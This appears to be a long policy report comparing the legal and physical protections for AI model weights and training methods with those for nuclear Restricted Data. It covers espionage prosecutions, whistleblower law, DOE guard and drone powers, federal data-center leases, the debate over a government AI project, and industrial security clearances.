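The company itself can only sue, but in civil court it must show that its account is more likely true than not, a much easier standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. A lawsuit helps most against a competitor with the money to pay damages.

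### Wen Ho Lee and the missing tapes

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen, worked on simulation codes in the weapons design division at Los Alamos. Between 1993 and 1997, he copied many files from the laboratory's classified computers to an unclassified system and then onto portable tapes. Investigators had suspected him of giving China the design of the W-88 warhead, but prosecutors never charged him with that. Investigators discovered the copying after the laboratory fired him in March 1999.

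That December a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts. Thirty-nine were under the Atomic Energy Act, alleged that he intended to injure the United States and help a foreign nation, and carried a possible life sentence. The other 20 were under section 793. He spent about nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement.

Prosecutors struggled to prove Lee's intent. They had no evidence that he had given the tapes to anyone. When the judge told them to identify the foreign nation he allegedly meant to help, they listed eight places, including Switzerland and Australia, on the theory that Lee might have wanted to impress future employers. An FBI agent admitted that his testimony that Lee had deceived a colleague was inaccurate. The government also might have had to reveal classified material in open court to prove its case.

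In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count under section 793, for keeping national defense information without authority. Judge James Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served and apologized for how the government had treated him. The plea agreement required Lee to explain under oath what he had done with the tapes. He said he had thrown the missing ones away, and the FBI searched the local landfill without finding them.

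An AI developer would be in a worse position if one of its engineers did the same thing. Suppose investigators find a copy of the model weights on a drive in his garage, and he says he wanted a backup. Section 1832 covers possession as well as copying, but only if the person intends someone other than the owner to profit. No general federal law makes it a crime to keep a trade secret at home, so prosecutors who couldn't prove that intent might have no other charge to bring. The company could fire him and sue to recover the drive, but it couldn't offer him a shorter prison term for revealing where the other copies went.

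### Jonathan and Diana Toebbe

Jonathan Toebbe, a civilian nuclear engineer for the US Navy, left much clearer evidence of his intent. In April 2020 he mailed sample documents about submarine reactors to a foreign government, reportedly Brazil's, and offered to sell more. (Much about naval reactors is still Restricted Data.) The foreign officials gave the package to the FBI, and an agent posing as their representative wrote back.

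The agent paid Toebbe $100,000 in cryptocurrency. In return, Toebbe left memory cards at agreed places while his wife, Diana, acted as a lookout. The FBI arrested them in October 2021, and prosecutors charged both under section 2274(a) with communicating Restricted Data and conspiring to do so. The prosecutors didn't have to show that the information reached a foreign country, because the section covers giving it to "any individual or person" with the necessary intent. Toebbe's letters showed that he thought he was dealing with a foreign government.

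Both pleaded guilty in February 2022. Their plea agreements would have given Jonathan at most 17 and a half years and Diana at most three, but Judge Gina Groh rejected them as too lenient. After new pleas, she sentenced Jonathan that November to more than 19 years. She gave Diana almost 22 because Diana had tried to send him letters from jail urging him to lie for her.

If an AI engineer had written the same letters about a training method, prosecutors could have charged him with attempted economic espionage and easily proved whom he meant to benefit. The maximum sentence would have been 15 years per count instead of life. In a case this clear, existing law gives an AI company protection fairly close to what the laboratories have.

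### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and permanent US resident, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centers. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. The files described Google's custom chips, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. According to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and alleged more than 1,000 in a later indictment.

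While still at Google, Linwei Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in China. He had an intern use his badge so that he would seem to be at the office when he was in China, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the trade secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

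Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge's reason, that no rational jury could be sure Ding "knew or intended during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe" that he would benefit the Chinese government. Some of the strongest evidence connecting him to the Chinese state came after that period, including his application to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai in late 2023, months after the uploads ended. Section 1831 doesn't fit well when a thief takes files for his own career and only later looks for a government to support him.

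On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The maximum for each remaining count was ten years, but the sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months. The judge thought that too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property," though in August he had found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026). The guidelines for theft depend heavily on financial loss, which is hard to measure when the owner still has its designs and no rival product has appeared.

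Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions covered five Chinese organizations (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions can make it harder for a company to profit from stolen secrets, and officials can impose them without persuading a jury.

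Prosecutors have used Section 1831 successfully when a state-owned buyer was involved. In 2014 a jury convicted Walter Liew, a California businessman, of conspiring to sell DuPont's method for making white pigment to companies controlled by the Chinese government, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. But in July 2026 prosecutors dropped their 15-year-old case against the Chinese companies a few days into the trial, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*.

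### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026, faces a different kind of charge. Prosecutors accuse him of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations. He has not been convicted. Dnews' *Υπάλληλος της ΑΙ κατηγορείται ότι «φύτεψε» συσκευή καταγραφής σε αίθουσα συνεδριάσεων* carries the BBC's account of the case, which relies on details from the FBI, prosecutors and OpenAI.

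OpenAI employees found the encrypted recorder on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the conference room television. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan asked a chatbot how to build and hide such a device, put the recorder there on September 28, and came back on October 5 to check on it. That day he left a bag unattended elsewhere in the building. OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second recorder. The company said it had no sign that anyone had taken source code, model weights or customer data.

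The FBI's director said that the alleged aim was to collect information about OpenAI's AI products, but prosecutors don't have to prove that. They also don't have to show that the conversations contained trade secrets or that a foreign government was involved. The recorder doesn't even have to have worked, because the Wiretap Act also covers attempts. Most of what prosecutors must prove is that Alfozan hid the device to record private conversations. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

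His lawyers might challenge the search of the bag. The constitutional limits on searches apply to the government, so private guards usually don't need a warrant. But if OpenAI's guards opened the bag because the FBI asked them to, a court could treat them as government agents and apply the same limits to them.

The Wiretap Act would offer less protection if an engineer recorded a meeting he was attending. The Act generally allows someone to record a conversation he takes part in, unless he does so to commit a crime or another legal wrong. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, but the maximum sentence for breaking that law is usually a year in jail. Neither law applies if the engineer only remembers what he heard.

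### A leak for no money

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer decides that nobody should own a powerful new training method. She posts a full description of it online under her own name. No one has paid her, and she has no new job waiting.

Prosecutors could try section 1831 by arguing that she knew laboratories controlled by the Chinese government would read it. After the Ding ruling, a general expectation that someone in China might benefit looks like weak evidence. The problem with section 1832 is that it requires an "intent to convert" the secret to someone else's economic benefit. She surely knew that rival companies would profit, but Congress seems to have distinguished between knowing this and intending it, because the same sentence has "intending or knowing" for harm to the owner but omits "knowing" for the economic benefit.

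She was allowed to read the files, so under *Van Buren* the computer crime law probably doesn't apply either. Prosecutors sometimes charge wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, when someone takes confidential business information. They would need to show that she deceived the company to obtain its property, which is difficult if she used her ordinary access and then published openly. California's criminal trade secret law may fit better, because it covers taking a secret with intent to deprive the owner of control over it, even if no one profits. The company can also sue her for disclosing the secret, whatever her reasons, but the method will still be public.

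If a Livermore physicist posted the simulation code for a warhead for the same reason, her good intentions would help her much less. Prosecutors could charge her under section 2274(b) and seek ten years in prison, because she had reason to believe that foreign governments would use the code. They could also charge her under section 793.

Congress could close the gap by making it a crime to disclose certain AI secrets without authority, regardless of motive. It has already done this for federal officials, who face up to a year in prison under section 1905 of Title 18 if they reveal business secrets they learned at work. An official who inspects an AI developer and leaks its training method therefore commits a federal crime, but an engineer at the company who leaks the same method might not.

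A law imposing criminal penalties for disclosing AI secrets would be easier to justify for model weights than for methods. An employee can tell which files contain the weights and is unlikely to publish terabytes of them by accident. It is much harder to separate a company's secret methods from an engineer's general skill, and an engineer might have to risk prison to find out how a court would separate them.

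### Why a company cannot write its own criminal law

A confidentiality agreement cannot create a crime. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812) that federal judges can't invent offenses, so a company and its employee can't either. The same is true when the government is the employer. The standard agreement that people with clearances sign includes a warning that they may face prosecution, but the penalties come from statutes that already apply.

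The agreement can still help prosecutors show that the company took reasonable steps to protect its secrets and that the employee knew they were confidential. In *Van Buren*, the Court rejected the government's argument that using a computer for a forbidden purpose was a crime. That reading would have let employers create new federal crimes by editing their computer policies, and the Court objected that it would make criminals of people who send a personal email or read the news on a work computer.

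A company also can't forbid certain disclosures. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person isn't liable under trade secret law for telling an official or a lawyer about a secret in confidence, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act also protects disclosures in sealed court filings. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to reporters or excuse breaking into a computer to get the evidence. It also gives little help to an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but can't identify any law the company has broken.

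California's SB 53 deals with part of that problem. A developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to investigate, and the company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may have to rely on older laws, which mostly protect her only if she believes the company has broken a rule.

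The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a pending bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect a wider group, including contractors. It would cover reports of serious dangers to public safety or national security, even if no law had been broken, and reports of security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An employee who told a federal regulator that half the staff could copy the model weights would be protected, even though her report would reveal sensitive details about the company's defenses. A confidentiality agreement couldn't waive these rights, but the bill would not give whistleblowers a right to publish the secrets.

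### Where cleared staff can take a complaint

People who work with Restricted Data can report to fewer people but can tell them more. Under a program that Congress ordered in 1999 for DOE's defense work, employees of the laboratories' contractors can report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or false statements made to Congress, even if their evidence is classified. They can take it to DOE's inspector general, the FBI, or members or cleared staff of the congressional committees that oversee the work, but they must follow security rules. If the laboratory then punishes them, they can file a complaint with DOE, which can hold a hearing and order the contractor to reinstate them.

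An AI engineer can show the evidence to her own lawyer under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, but a laboratory employee's lawyer would need a clearance and DOE's permission to see it. If the employee goes to a newspaper, she can't count on arguing that the public needed to know, because courts have not accepted that defense under the Espionage Act. DOE can also suspend her clearance. A 2012 presidential directive forbids agencies to do this in retaliation for a lawful report, but she would have to show that retaliation was the reason, and *Egan* limits her chances of getting a court to review the suspension.

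An AI engineer who takes the same kind of evidence to a newspaper risks her job and a lawsuit, and possibly prosecution if she took files she had no right to open. If all such disclosures were crimes, her position would be much closer to the laboratory employee's, but no inspector general or cleared congressional staff would be responsible for her company. Congress provided those channels for the laboratories in the same 1999 act that raised the fines for disclosing Restricted Data.

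## Government ownership and armed protection of the sites

A weapons designer at Los Alamos works for a private company, but the government owns her office, her computer and nearly everything she writes on it. Armed guards with federal powers of arrest protect the site. An AI developer can hire guards and build a fence, but its guards have only the powers state law gives them.

### The contract for Los Alamos

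Triad National Security, a partnership of Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System, has run Los Alamos since November 2018. By January 2026 the government had committed more than $32 billion to Triad's contract with NNSA. The government reimburses Triad's costs and pays it a yearly fee, part of which depends on performance. Triad earned $33.1 million of a possible $40.8 million in the first year and $47.2 million of a possible $49.7 million in the sixth.

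The government owns the land and the buildings. When Triad buys equipment at the government's expense, ownership normally passes straight from the seller to the government. The government also owns the technical data and software that Triad first produces under the contract, and most other records. Triad owns its personnel files, legal papers and internal corporate records, but the government can inspect and copy records that Triad creates under the contract, including those it owns. If a company developed software at its own expense and keeps it as a trade secret, the government gets only limited rights to use it.

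The contract's security clause makes Triad responsible for protecting classified information against espionage, sabotage, theft and loss. Before choosing someone for a job that needs a clearance, Triad must check the applicant's education, recent employers and credit, and test for illegal drugs. It must report changes in its foreign ownership, and NNSA can end the contract if Triad can't or won't deal with a foreign influence problem.

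Another clause requires Triad to follow a list of DOE directives. DOE's orders on its general security program (470.4B) and on handling classified information (471.6) bind operators through lists like this one. NNSA can add a directive without Triad's agreement, but it must first ask Triad what the change would cost and how it would affect the work. Triad has 30 days to answer. An AI developer could ask its cloud supplier for the same right, but few suppliers would let a customer rewrite their security rules mid-contract.

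The size of a fee cut depends on the harm a security failure caused or could reasonably have caused. NNSA can take 26 to 100 percent of the period's fee for "exceptionally grave damage to the national security," such as might follow a loss of Top Secret weapons data. It can take 11 to 25 percent for serious damage and up to 10 percent for lesser failures, including simple inattention. Mitigating facts can reduce these amounts. Triad can also lose money for failing to report a loss promptly.

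NNSA reduced the operator's 2012 fee by about $12 million after a break-in that July at Y-12, a government-owned weapons plant in Tennessee. An 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at night and reached the outer wall of the building that stores highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on it and waited for someone to come. DOE's inspector general found broken cameras, ignored alarms and "troubling displays of ineptitude."

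NNSA can also replace the operator. It alone decides whether to extend Triad's contract. According to GovConWire, it has used all five of its one-year options, which extend the contract to October 30, 2028. It can end the contract earlier if it decides that this is in the government's interest, even if Triad has done nothing wrong. With approval from the head of NNSA or the Secretary of Energy, it can also make Triad remove an employee from the work, including the laboratory's director.

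A departing operator must hand over the government's records, unfinished work and any classified material. Most of the staff stay. When Triad took over from Los Alamos National Security in 2018, the designers kept their jobs and the codes stayed on the same machines. NNSA has also sought bids to run the Savannah River Site, a weapons materials site in South Carolina, under a contract it said could last just over 20 years. If the government lost confidence in an AI developer's managers, it would have no comparable way to remove them and keep the models.

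### Guards, fences and airspace

The guards' powers come from section 2201(k) of Title 42, which lets the Secretary of Energy authorize employees of DOE and its contractors to carry firearms on duty and make some arrests without a warrant (Federal Register, 2015). A contractor's guard can arrest someone only in the area of the offense or while the person is fleeing from it.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* lists the crimes for which guards can make arrests, including sabotage, theft of government property and the Restricted Data offenses. A guard can arrest someone for a felony on reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed it, but for a misdemeanor such as trespass, the guard must be present when it happens. The 1985 text defined this as seeing the offense, so a report from a colleague was not enough. After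 an arrest, the guards must hand the person over to the FBI, US marshals or local police as soon as practicable. They generally can't question the person themselves, except for urgent reasons such as finding a bomb.

Guards may use deadly force only when lesser means have failed or could not reasonably work. They may use it to protect someone from imminent death or serious injury. They may also use it to stop the theft or sabotage of a nuclear weapon, or of enough plutonium or enriched uranium to fall in DOE's higher protection categories. They may shoot at fleeing offenders only if those offenders committed one of these acts or threaten serious violence while escaping.

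Guards at the sites can't use deadly force just to stop the theft of classified information. A guard who sees a man running for the fence with a drive full of warhead designs can chase, tackle and arrest him, but can't shoot him just to recover the drive. An AI developer that moved its weights to Los Alamos would therefore not get guards who could use deadly force just to protect them.

Trespassing on DOE property is a federal offense under section 2278a if DOE has posted the required notices. The maximum penalty is a $1,000 fine on open land, or a $5,000 fine and a year in jail if a fence, wall or other barrier encloses the area, although the general sentencing law allows larger fines. Prosecutors first charged the Y-12 activists with this misdemeanor and later added felonies. A jury convicted them of sabotage and of damaging government property, but an appeals court overturned the sabotage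 convictions.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restricts flights over Los Alamos, and since December 2017 it has separately banned drones up to 400 feet above the site. In section 2661 of Title 50, Congress also authorized DOE to track, jam, seize or destroy drones that threaten designated sites, mainly sites that store or use special nuclear material. Without that statute, DOE's guards could violate federal laws against wiretapping and damaging aircraft by taking these actions.

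### A drone and a van at the fence

A small drone hovers over a fence at two in the morning, and an unknown van idles a few yards outside. The drone may belong to a hobbyist, but it could also be photographing guard posts or carrying a device that tries to get into the building's wireless network. The van could hold the pilot, listening equipment or explosives.

If this happens beside the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, the guards can trace the drone's radio signal to its pilot. If they judge the drone a threat under the rules DOE has worked out with the FAA, they can jam it or bring it down, and keep it. If the van is on posted DOE land without permission, they can arrest the people in it for trespass, because the offense is happening in front of them. They can then search those people, and the area within their reach, for weapons and evidence. If the van is on a public road, the guards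 need reasonable grounds to suspect one of the listed felonies before they can arrest anyone, because parking suspiciously is not a crime. Otherwise they can ask the driver what he is doing and call the county police or the FBI.

Guards at a private data center in Texas can film a drone, read the identification signal that most drones must broadcast, and call the police. They can't legally shoot it down, because federal law treats it as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft can bring up to 20 years in prison. Jamming it would break communications law. A statute passed in December 2025 lets state and local police with federal training and approved equipment stop threatening drones, but the police have to arrive before the drone leaves.

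The flight may not be illegal. In 2016 Congress told the FAA to set up a process through which the owners of certain sites could ask for drone restrictions, and the FAA missed its deadline by years. Congress named power plants, refineries and amusement parks but not data centers, so a data center's owner would have to argue that it belongs among the "other locations" that deserve protection.

Private guards at a company site in Texas can order a van off the company's land and call the police if the driver refuses. If the van is parked on a public road, they can write down its license plate, but they can't make the driver identify himself or open the doors. But state law sometimes gives private guards more freedom than federal guards have. Texas allows deadly force in some cases to stop a theft at night, so a guard there might lawfully shoot a man carrying off a server when a guard at Los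 Alamos could not.

### What ownership adds

Many of these powers don't require the government to own the site. Section 2201(k) covers contractors' guards who protect federal property at places "owned by or contracted to" the United States. The U.S. Code's *Arrest authority* lets NASA's contractor guards make arrests while protecting property that the United States owns, leases or controls.

Congress can also grant these powers for sites that are neither nuclear nor secret. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 100-531* (1988) authorized firearms and arrest powers for guards at the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store of crude oil, and made trespass there an offense. Congress has also let guards at some privately owned nuclear plants carry weapons that state law would forbid. It could pass a similar law for a private data center that holds important model weights, with a trespass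 offense and a drone rule. The company would have to ask Congress for these powers, but it could keep ownership of the building.

A contract with DOE would achieve less. If DOE kept some of its own classified equipment in a company's data center, it could authorize guards there to protect that equipment. That authority would not let them arrest someone for stealing the company's weights from the next room, unless the thief also committed one of the listed crimes.

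Ownership mainly gives the government final authority over the site. A company that owns its data center can sell it, borrow against it or decide that a new security wall costs too much. If the company goes bankrupt, its creditors have claims on the machines. The government can restrict these choices through a contract or a statute, but at a site it owns, it can usually give an order instead. States also can't directly regulate the federal government's own activities unless Congress allows it, so DOE doesn't need county zoning approval to build a higher fence.

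### OpenAI's models on Venado

OpenAI has already put a commercial model inside a weapons laboratory. In January 2025 it agreed with the government to install one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Microsoft, which then supplied much of OpenAI's computing, was to help, and scientists at Livermore and Sandia would also have access. By late August Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3, the Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced.

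OpenAI almost certainly still owns the weights. The announcements describe a partnership to install and use its models, not a sale. Triad's contract also preserves a company's rights in software the company developed with its own money and keeps as a trade secret, although the parties could have agreed on other terms. The government owns the supercomputer and the drives, so someone who walked out with a drive would be stealing federal property as well as OpenAI's secret, and the guards could arrest him.

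The laboratory controls who can use the model. Users need security clearances, so an OpenAI engineer without one can't log in to see how her company's model behaves. When OpenAI announced the deal, it said that its cleared researchers would advise on safety and that it would carefully review how the model is used.

On the same machine, trade secret law protects the model's weights, and the Atomic Energy Act protects any weapons data that scientists type into the model. If the laboratory trained the model further on warhead designs, OpenAI could own most of the new file's contents and still have no right to take the file back.

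This arrangement protects the laboratory's questions better than it protects OpenAI's weights. OpenAI was selling access to o3 from commercial data centers while Los Alamos ran its copy behind armed guards, so a thief who wanted the weights could attack whichever copy was easiest to reach. To protect a model as well as a weapons laboratory could, a developer would have to keep every copy at a similarly guarded site, and it would then struggle to sell the model to the public.

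### Private data centers on DOE land

At Savannah River, the government would own the land and a private company would own the data center. In April 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy identified 16 federal sites that could hold AI data centers. That July it chose four to go forward: Savannah River, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and the Idaho National Laboratory. The Savannah River offer covered ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres, according to World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*. The National Nuclear Security Administration asked for a tenant to finance, build, own, run and eventually dismantle the data center under a long lease.

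In July 2026 NNSA picked Amentum, an engineering company that does a lot of government work, to negotiate that lease (NNSA, 2026). The plan is for a one-gigawatt data center with about two gigawatts of its own generation, first from natural gas and later from nuclear power. NNSA said it had not awarded a final lease.

The model weights on these machines would belong to Amentum's customers or to whoever licensed the models to them. Keeping the weights on federal land would not make them classified or automatically require the engineers to hold clearances. The tenant would presumably control its own doors and networks, while NNSA controlled the surrounding roads and gates, but the lease will have to specify who is responsible for which parts of security.

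DOE's trespass law can cover the land as long as it stays in DOE's custody. The guards' power to arrest for theft is narrower and applies only when the crime involves United States property in the custody of DOE or its contractors. If someone stole a tenant's server, the guards might be able to arrest him for trespass but not for the theft. DOE's powers to act against drones might not cover a tenant's building either, unless a drone also threatened a nearby nuclear facility.

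A tenant would get a remote site, a federal landlord and neighbors experienced in security. These would give some protection against burglars, but much less against a foreign intelligence service that recruits an engineer or breaks in through the network. The projects' stated purposes are cheaper energy and faster construction, not keeping model weights secret.

### The argument over a government AI project

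Some people want to move the training of the most advanced AI models into a government project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would take charge of the leading effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought this could happen without formal nationalization. The companies might join more or less voluntarily and work with the government as defense contractors do, while the core researchers moved to a secure site.

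He argues that companies can't keep out the best foreign intelligence services by themselves, because they lack the government's powers to vet staff, prosecute leakers and guard buildings. He also argues that a technology that could decide a war should be under a military chain of command headed by elected leaders, not under a startup's chief executive.

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the government on AI security, examined what such a project would need. After interviewing security specialists, it concluded that existing data centers were badly exposed to spying and sabotage. It described an attack costing around $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data center for months. Gladstone recommended building security in from the start, because many critical components come from China and protection is hard to add to a finished building.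 It also warned that whoever ran the project could gain dangerous power and would need close oversight.

These are good reasons for more protection, but they don't show that the government must own the project. Congress could give a private site most of the powers Aschenbrenner mentions, and the government could pay for stronger walls without buying the company. Government-owned sites have also failed. Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project, and protesters broke into Y-12 despite its fences, cameras and armed guards. The second part of Aschenbrenner's argument, about who decides how to use the model, makes a better case for ownership because an owner has more control over that decision than a regulator does.

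It is also the part that worries opponents most. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024) that merging the leading efforts would concentrate power, since no rival developer would be left to check the merged project. A president who controlled the only superintelligent system might not need the officials and soldiers who can now refuse an illegal order. Supporters reply that a company's chief executive is even less accountable, and that the government at least has elections, courts and Congress.

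Secrecy weakens that reply. Harry Truman led a Senate investigation into wartime spending and then became vice president, but he learned the full story of the atomic bomb only after he became president in April 1945. Cleared members of Congress and an independent inspector general could provide better oversight than that. But those checks would have to exist before the system became powerful, and people racing to build the system are seldom eager to set them up.

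Staffing is a more immediate problem. The citizenship rule for clearances would exclude some of the industry's researchers, and matching industry pay would be difficult. The Los Alamos contract caps the government's reimbursement for each key manager's pay at a federal limit, which was about $670,000 in 2025. That year *The New York Times* reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher roughly $250 million over four years. That averages about $62.5 million a year, more than the $51.9 million in fees that Triad could earn for running the whole laboratory in the contract's eighth year.

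Thousands of engineers seem unlikely to move to a guarded site and give up their shares while competitors abroad are hiring, and those who refused would take a great deal of knowledge with them. Supporters can answer that the wartime bomb project hired foreigners, that many scientists joined it for reasons other than money, and that Congress could raise the cap. They might be right about a small core team.

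Finally, the government would need authority from Congress to seize an AI company, and it would have to pay for what it took. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without such authority, even during the Korean War. Even with it, the Fifth Amendment would require fair compensation. The Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under that amendment, so the government might have to pay for training methods as well as buildings and chips. The leading developers are each worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors who feared a seizure might also stop funding the next company, leaving the government to fund that research too.

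Instead of buying a company, the government could build its own site and hire the company to run it. It did this in the Second World War, when DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. This worked partly because almost nothing existed beforehand. The government owned the plant from the first day, and the secret information was produced there. When an AI project began, thousands of people would already know its methods, its models would be on commercial servers, and foreign intelligence services may have stolen some of both.

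## Private companies that hold nuclear secrets

BWX Technologies, a publicly traded company, builds the reactors for the US Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers in a factory it owns in Lynchburg, Virginia. Its engineers work with classified reactor designs behind armed guards. The government extends its secrecy powers to this company and site, which it doesn't own, by attaching conditions to something the company wants: a permit to see the data, a license to handle the uranium, or a contract.

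### Permits to see Restricted Data

DOE can show Restricted Data to a business that does no work for the government. Under the eCFR's *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*, the applicant must want the data for a civil use in its own business, trade or profession. DOE offers mostly information on enrichment, reactors and plutonium production, along with a few older items, such as data on a nuclear ramjet engine that the government abandoned in 1964. It won't release weapon designs or anything Top Secret under these permits.

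Employees can apply only through their employer. Noncitizens and foreign corporations can't apply. An American corporation with foreign owners often can, unless those owners come from certain listed countries. The test is stricter for enrichment data. The company generally has to be free of foreign ownership, control or influence, and show that it has the skill, managers and money to play a significant part in enriching uranium or building the equipment for it.

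Even with the permit, each employee who will see the data needs a DOE clearance. The company pays for the clearances and for any copying and consulting by DOE. Detailed enrichment data cost another $25,000. The permit normally lasts two years, and the company must file a complete new application to renew it.

The other terms of an enrichment permit could burden a company far more than the fee. The company must report its results to DOE every quarter and let inspectors see its experimental equipment. It must license its inventions and technical know-how to the government for enrichment work at a reasonable royalty and, if DOE asks, to other companies, including foreign ones. It can share Restricted Data it developed under the permit only with recipients DOE has approved. These terms apply even if the company doesn't want to see DOE's own data. An AI developer would probably refuse a similar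 deal for its training methods, because a competitor could end up using them for a fee.

A separate rule, the Department of Energy's *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees* (2017), covers physical security. The company first sends DOE a security plan, which must include a floor plan, according to FindLaw's *Request for security facility approval*. DOE then surveys the building. The company must keep documents in approved safes or vaults and change the combinations at least once a year. Anything too big to lock up must be kept in a walled-off area with a cleared person at every unlocked entrance during working hours. If the area needs armed guards, they must hold clearances and carry sidearms of at least 9mm. DOE must approve any computer that stores the data, and can inspect the premises whenever it thinks this is necessary. If DOE revokes its approval because the company has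 become a security risk, the company must immediately hand over all its Restricted Data.

So the government can impose most of a laboratory's security routine on a private building, but it has seldom done so with permits. When the Department of Energy (DOE) revised the security rule in 2017, it noted that the number of permit holders had historically been "between zero and five," and nobody had commented on its draft. The permit rules might also lapse. PolicyRisk's *DOE Rules Will Self-Destruct Unless Renewed Every Five Years* reports that a zero-based regulating rule would have made both sets expire after five years unless DOE extended them. DOE withdrew that rule, but an identical proposal is still pending, according to Foley & Lardner.

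An AI developer could apply for a permit if it wanted to train a model on, say, classified reactor data. The permit would cover those data and any Restricted Data the work produced, but not the rest of the company's research.

### The facility clearance

Most companies that hold government secrets do so under the National Industrial Security Program, which requires a facility clearance. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor the company, which can't apply for its own clearance. The company must also need classified information to meet a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign one. An AI developer that only wants government help to protect its own models meets neither condition.

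The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles these clearances for the Defense Department and many other agencies. The company must be organized under American law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of honest dealing. Three of its officers need personal clearances: the senior manager with final authority over the facility, the facility security officer, and the official in charge of the insider threat program. The security officer and the insider threat official must be U.S. citizens. In practice the senior manager must be one too, because the government reserves ordinary clearances for citizens. DCSA may let the company formally exclude other executives and directors from classified matters instead of clearing them.

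Cleared companies need separate approval from the agency to store secrets on their own premises, so some only send staff to work at government sites.

When DCSA's inspectors visit, they check the safes, the classified computers and the lists of who has access. They interview employees and ask whether anyone has failed to report a foreign contact. They also look for changes in ownership. The company must inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify to the agency that it has done so.

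An AI company can't use one classified contract to get the government to vet its whole research staff, because it may request only as many personal clearances as its classified work needs. The eCFR forbids using such requests "to establish a cache of cleared employees." The company also learns little from the vetting. Its security officer can read an employee's SF-86 to check that it is complete, but can't use the answers for anything else.

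The government can end the clearance when the company no longer needs classified information, or revoke it if the company can't or won't protect that information. The company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. For smaller problems, the government can temporarily invalidate the clearance. The company then can't win new classified contracts, but it may continue existing work if the customer agrees.

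### Foreign owners

A company with foreign shareholders can still get a clearance. Under the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, officials assess whether a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a contract. If so, the company and the government agree on a way to limit that power.

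| Arrangement | When officials use it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign shareholder can't elect a director | The board formally undertakes to keep the shareholder away from classified work |
| Security control agreement | The shareholder can have a director but doesn't control the company | At least one outside director must be a cleared US citizen |
| Special security agreement | The foreign owner controls the company | Outside directors outnumber the owner's, and the company needs extra approval for the most sensitive secrets |
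| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The foreign owner controls the company and officials want it out of most decisions | Cleared US citizens approved by the government exercise most of the owner's rights |

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British citizen who owns 10 percent of a company's voting stock but can't appoint a director. A board resolution may be enough to address this foreign ownership. Even a 5 percent holding can require a resolution, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation Commercial Space Era*, and an investor's veto over board decisions may require a stricter arrangement.

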